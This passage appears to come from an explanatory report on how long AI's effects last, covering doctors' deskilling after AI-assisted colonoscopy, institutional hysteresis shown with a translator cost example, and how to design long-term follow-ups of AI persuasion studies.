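|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points in unaided detection has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

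Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They are cautious about this because they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the two periods differed in other ways. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop in detection rates remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of examinations also nearly doubled, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might examine less thoroughly, and the researchers did not have the length of each examination. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

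The last row of the table shows that doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than the same group had found without it a few months before, even though earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing AI with unaided doctors whom AI had already made worse at detection. Alternatively, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower both later figures without any loss of skill. These data can't separate the two explanations.

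Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on research by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from the spots the system marks, so the effect on their skills could differ between hospitals or between the first months and later years.

Even if the Polish doctors did get worse, this study doesn't show whether they would recover, because they were still using AI on some days during the period when the researchers measured their unaided work. Recovery would depend on why they got worse. If they had merely stopped paying full attention, they might return to their old standard within days of losing the AI, but if they had lost the ability to recognise a flat, pale adenoma, they would need practice.

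To test whether lost skills return, a hospital could switch the AI system off for several months and track detection rates. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 22.4% from one of 28.4% takes about 800 examinations in each period, which is nearly two months' work for all four Polish centres together. Good evidence on whether skills return after people stop using AI still seems to be lacking, in medicine and elsewhere, so a half-life for lost skill would be a guess.

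### Institutions that don't switch back

Once the cause of a change is removed, a slow system eventually returns to its old state, but a system with hysteresis stays in its new state until something pushes it back. Some British lakes may behave a little like this, since new species have moved in as the acid has gone.

Organisations can show hysteresis because rebuilding something often costs more than keeping it. Suppose a city council pays its translators £50,000 a month, then replaces them with an AI service that charges £40,000. Later the AI's price rises to £55,000. The council would now be better off if it had kept its translators, but recruiting and training new ones would cost £360,000. If it wants to recover that within three years, it needs to save £10,000 a month by switching back, so it stays with the AI until the price passes £60,000.

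| Monthly price of the AI service | A council that kept its translators | A council that let them go |
|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | Switches to AI | Stays with AI |
| £55,000 | Keeps its translators | Stays with AI |
| £65,000 | Keeps its translators | Rehires |

At £55,000, two councils with the same needs and prices act differently because of a decision one of them made years before. A residence time can't describe this, because the second council could stay as it is for one year or for thirty, depending on when the price rises again.

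Training could be harder to restore than staff numbers. If hospitals taught new doctors to do colonoscopies only with AI, they could still safely switch the AI off while older doctors were working. Once those doctors retired, few people could do the examination well without AI or teach others to. The Polish study included no trainees, so it can't show whether this is starting to happen.

Showing hysteresis after AI adoption requires evidence that an organisation gave up staff, training or a procedure because of an AI system, then failed to restore it after the system had gone or stopped being worthwhile. Many organisations may have made such cuts, but they would also make them if AI were a sensible and permanent improvement. There is little evidence on whether organisations fail to restore what they cut, as expected with such a new technology, so hysteresis in institutions is a reasonable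 worry but has not been measured so far.

### Fading, repair and no way back

An effect can have a half-life only if it fades by itself. Some effects last until somebody repairs them, and others never end.

| Course after exposure stops | Example | What the duration depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fades by itself | Most of a shift in opinion about policy | How fast people drift back |
| Lasts until someone repairs it | A training programme that a hospital has closed | When the repair starts and how long it takes |
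| Has no way back | A death, or a medical history that has become public | Nothing anyone does afterwards |

Beliefs can belong in either of the first two rows. The part of an opinion that remains after ten months may need a counterargument to remove it, even though the rest faded without one. Looking at an effect too early also makes it easy to put it in the wrong row. After a month, a skill that is slowly coming back might look the same as one that needs retraining.

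A temporary effect on people can also have lasting consequences. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who'd had an unrelated chat. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another chance to donate and could detect no remaining effect, but the charity still had the money from the first donations. Similarly, if a campaign shifts opinions only on election day, the result is lasting, and how long the shift in opinion lasts matters very little.

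A few permanent harms make an average duration useless, as the long tail does for carbon dioxide. If 99% of the harms from an AI system end within a month and 1% are permanent, the average duration is infinite, even though nearly everyone affected recovers quickly. Permanent harms are better reported separately.

### From weeks to years

Follow-ups of a few weeks can't show whether effects last for years. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion again after as long as ten months, but even their result leaves the long-term effect uncertain. It fits a curve that would leave about 1% of the effect after three years, and it fits equally well with a curve in which 14% of the effect never fades. Follow-ups of one conversation also can't show what happens to somebody who talks to a chatbot every day from the age of twelve.

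Longer studies would need many participants because the effects left to detect would be small. If a conversation shifts opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and 10% of that shift remains after several years, reliably detecting the remaining 0.036 standard deviations takes about 24,000 people at the final survey, split evenly between two groups. Velez and colleagues more than halved their margin of error by adjusting for participants' answers from before the experiment. With the same adjustment, about 5,000 people would be enough if those answers predicted opinions equally well years later, but they probably wouldn't.

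Researchers would need several early surveys to catch the fast part of the decline, then others after one, two and five years. Surveying the same people too often might remind them of the original conversation, so it would be better to randomly assign different people to different dates. Researchers would also have to track who drops out. In the ten-month follow-up, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, but equal return rates may be hard to maintain for a decade.

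The control group is the hardest part because more than a billion people use AI, and over five years nearly everyone in the group would have many conversations with chatbots of their own. If those conversations changed them in the same direction as the experiment changed the others, the difference between the groups would shrink, and the researchers would mistake this for a fading effect. To study skills and institutions, hospitals could avoid some of this problem by introducing AI to departments in a random order, later withdrawing it from a few chosen at random, and measuring staffing and unaided performance throughout. They would have to start while some departments still don't use AI.
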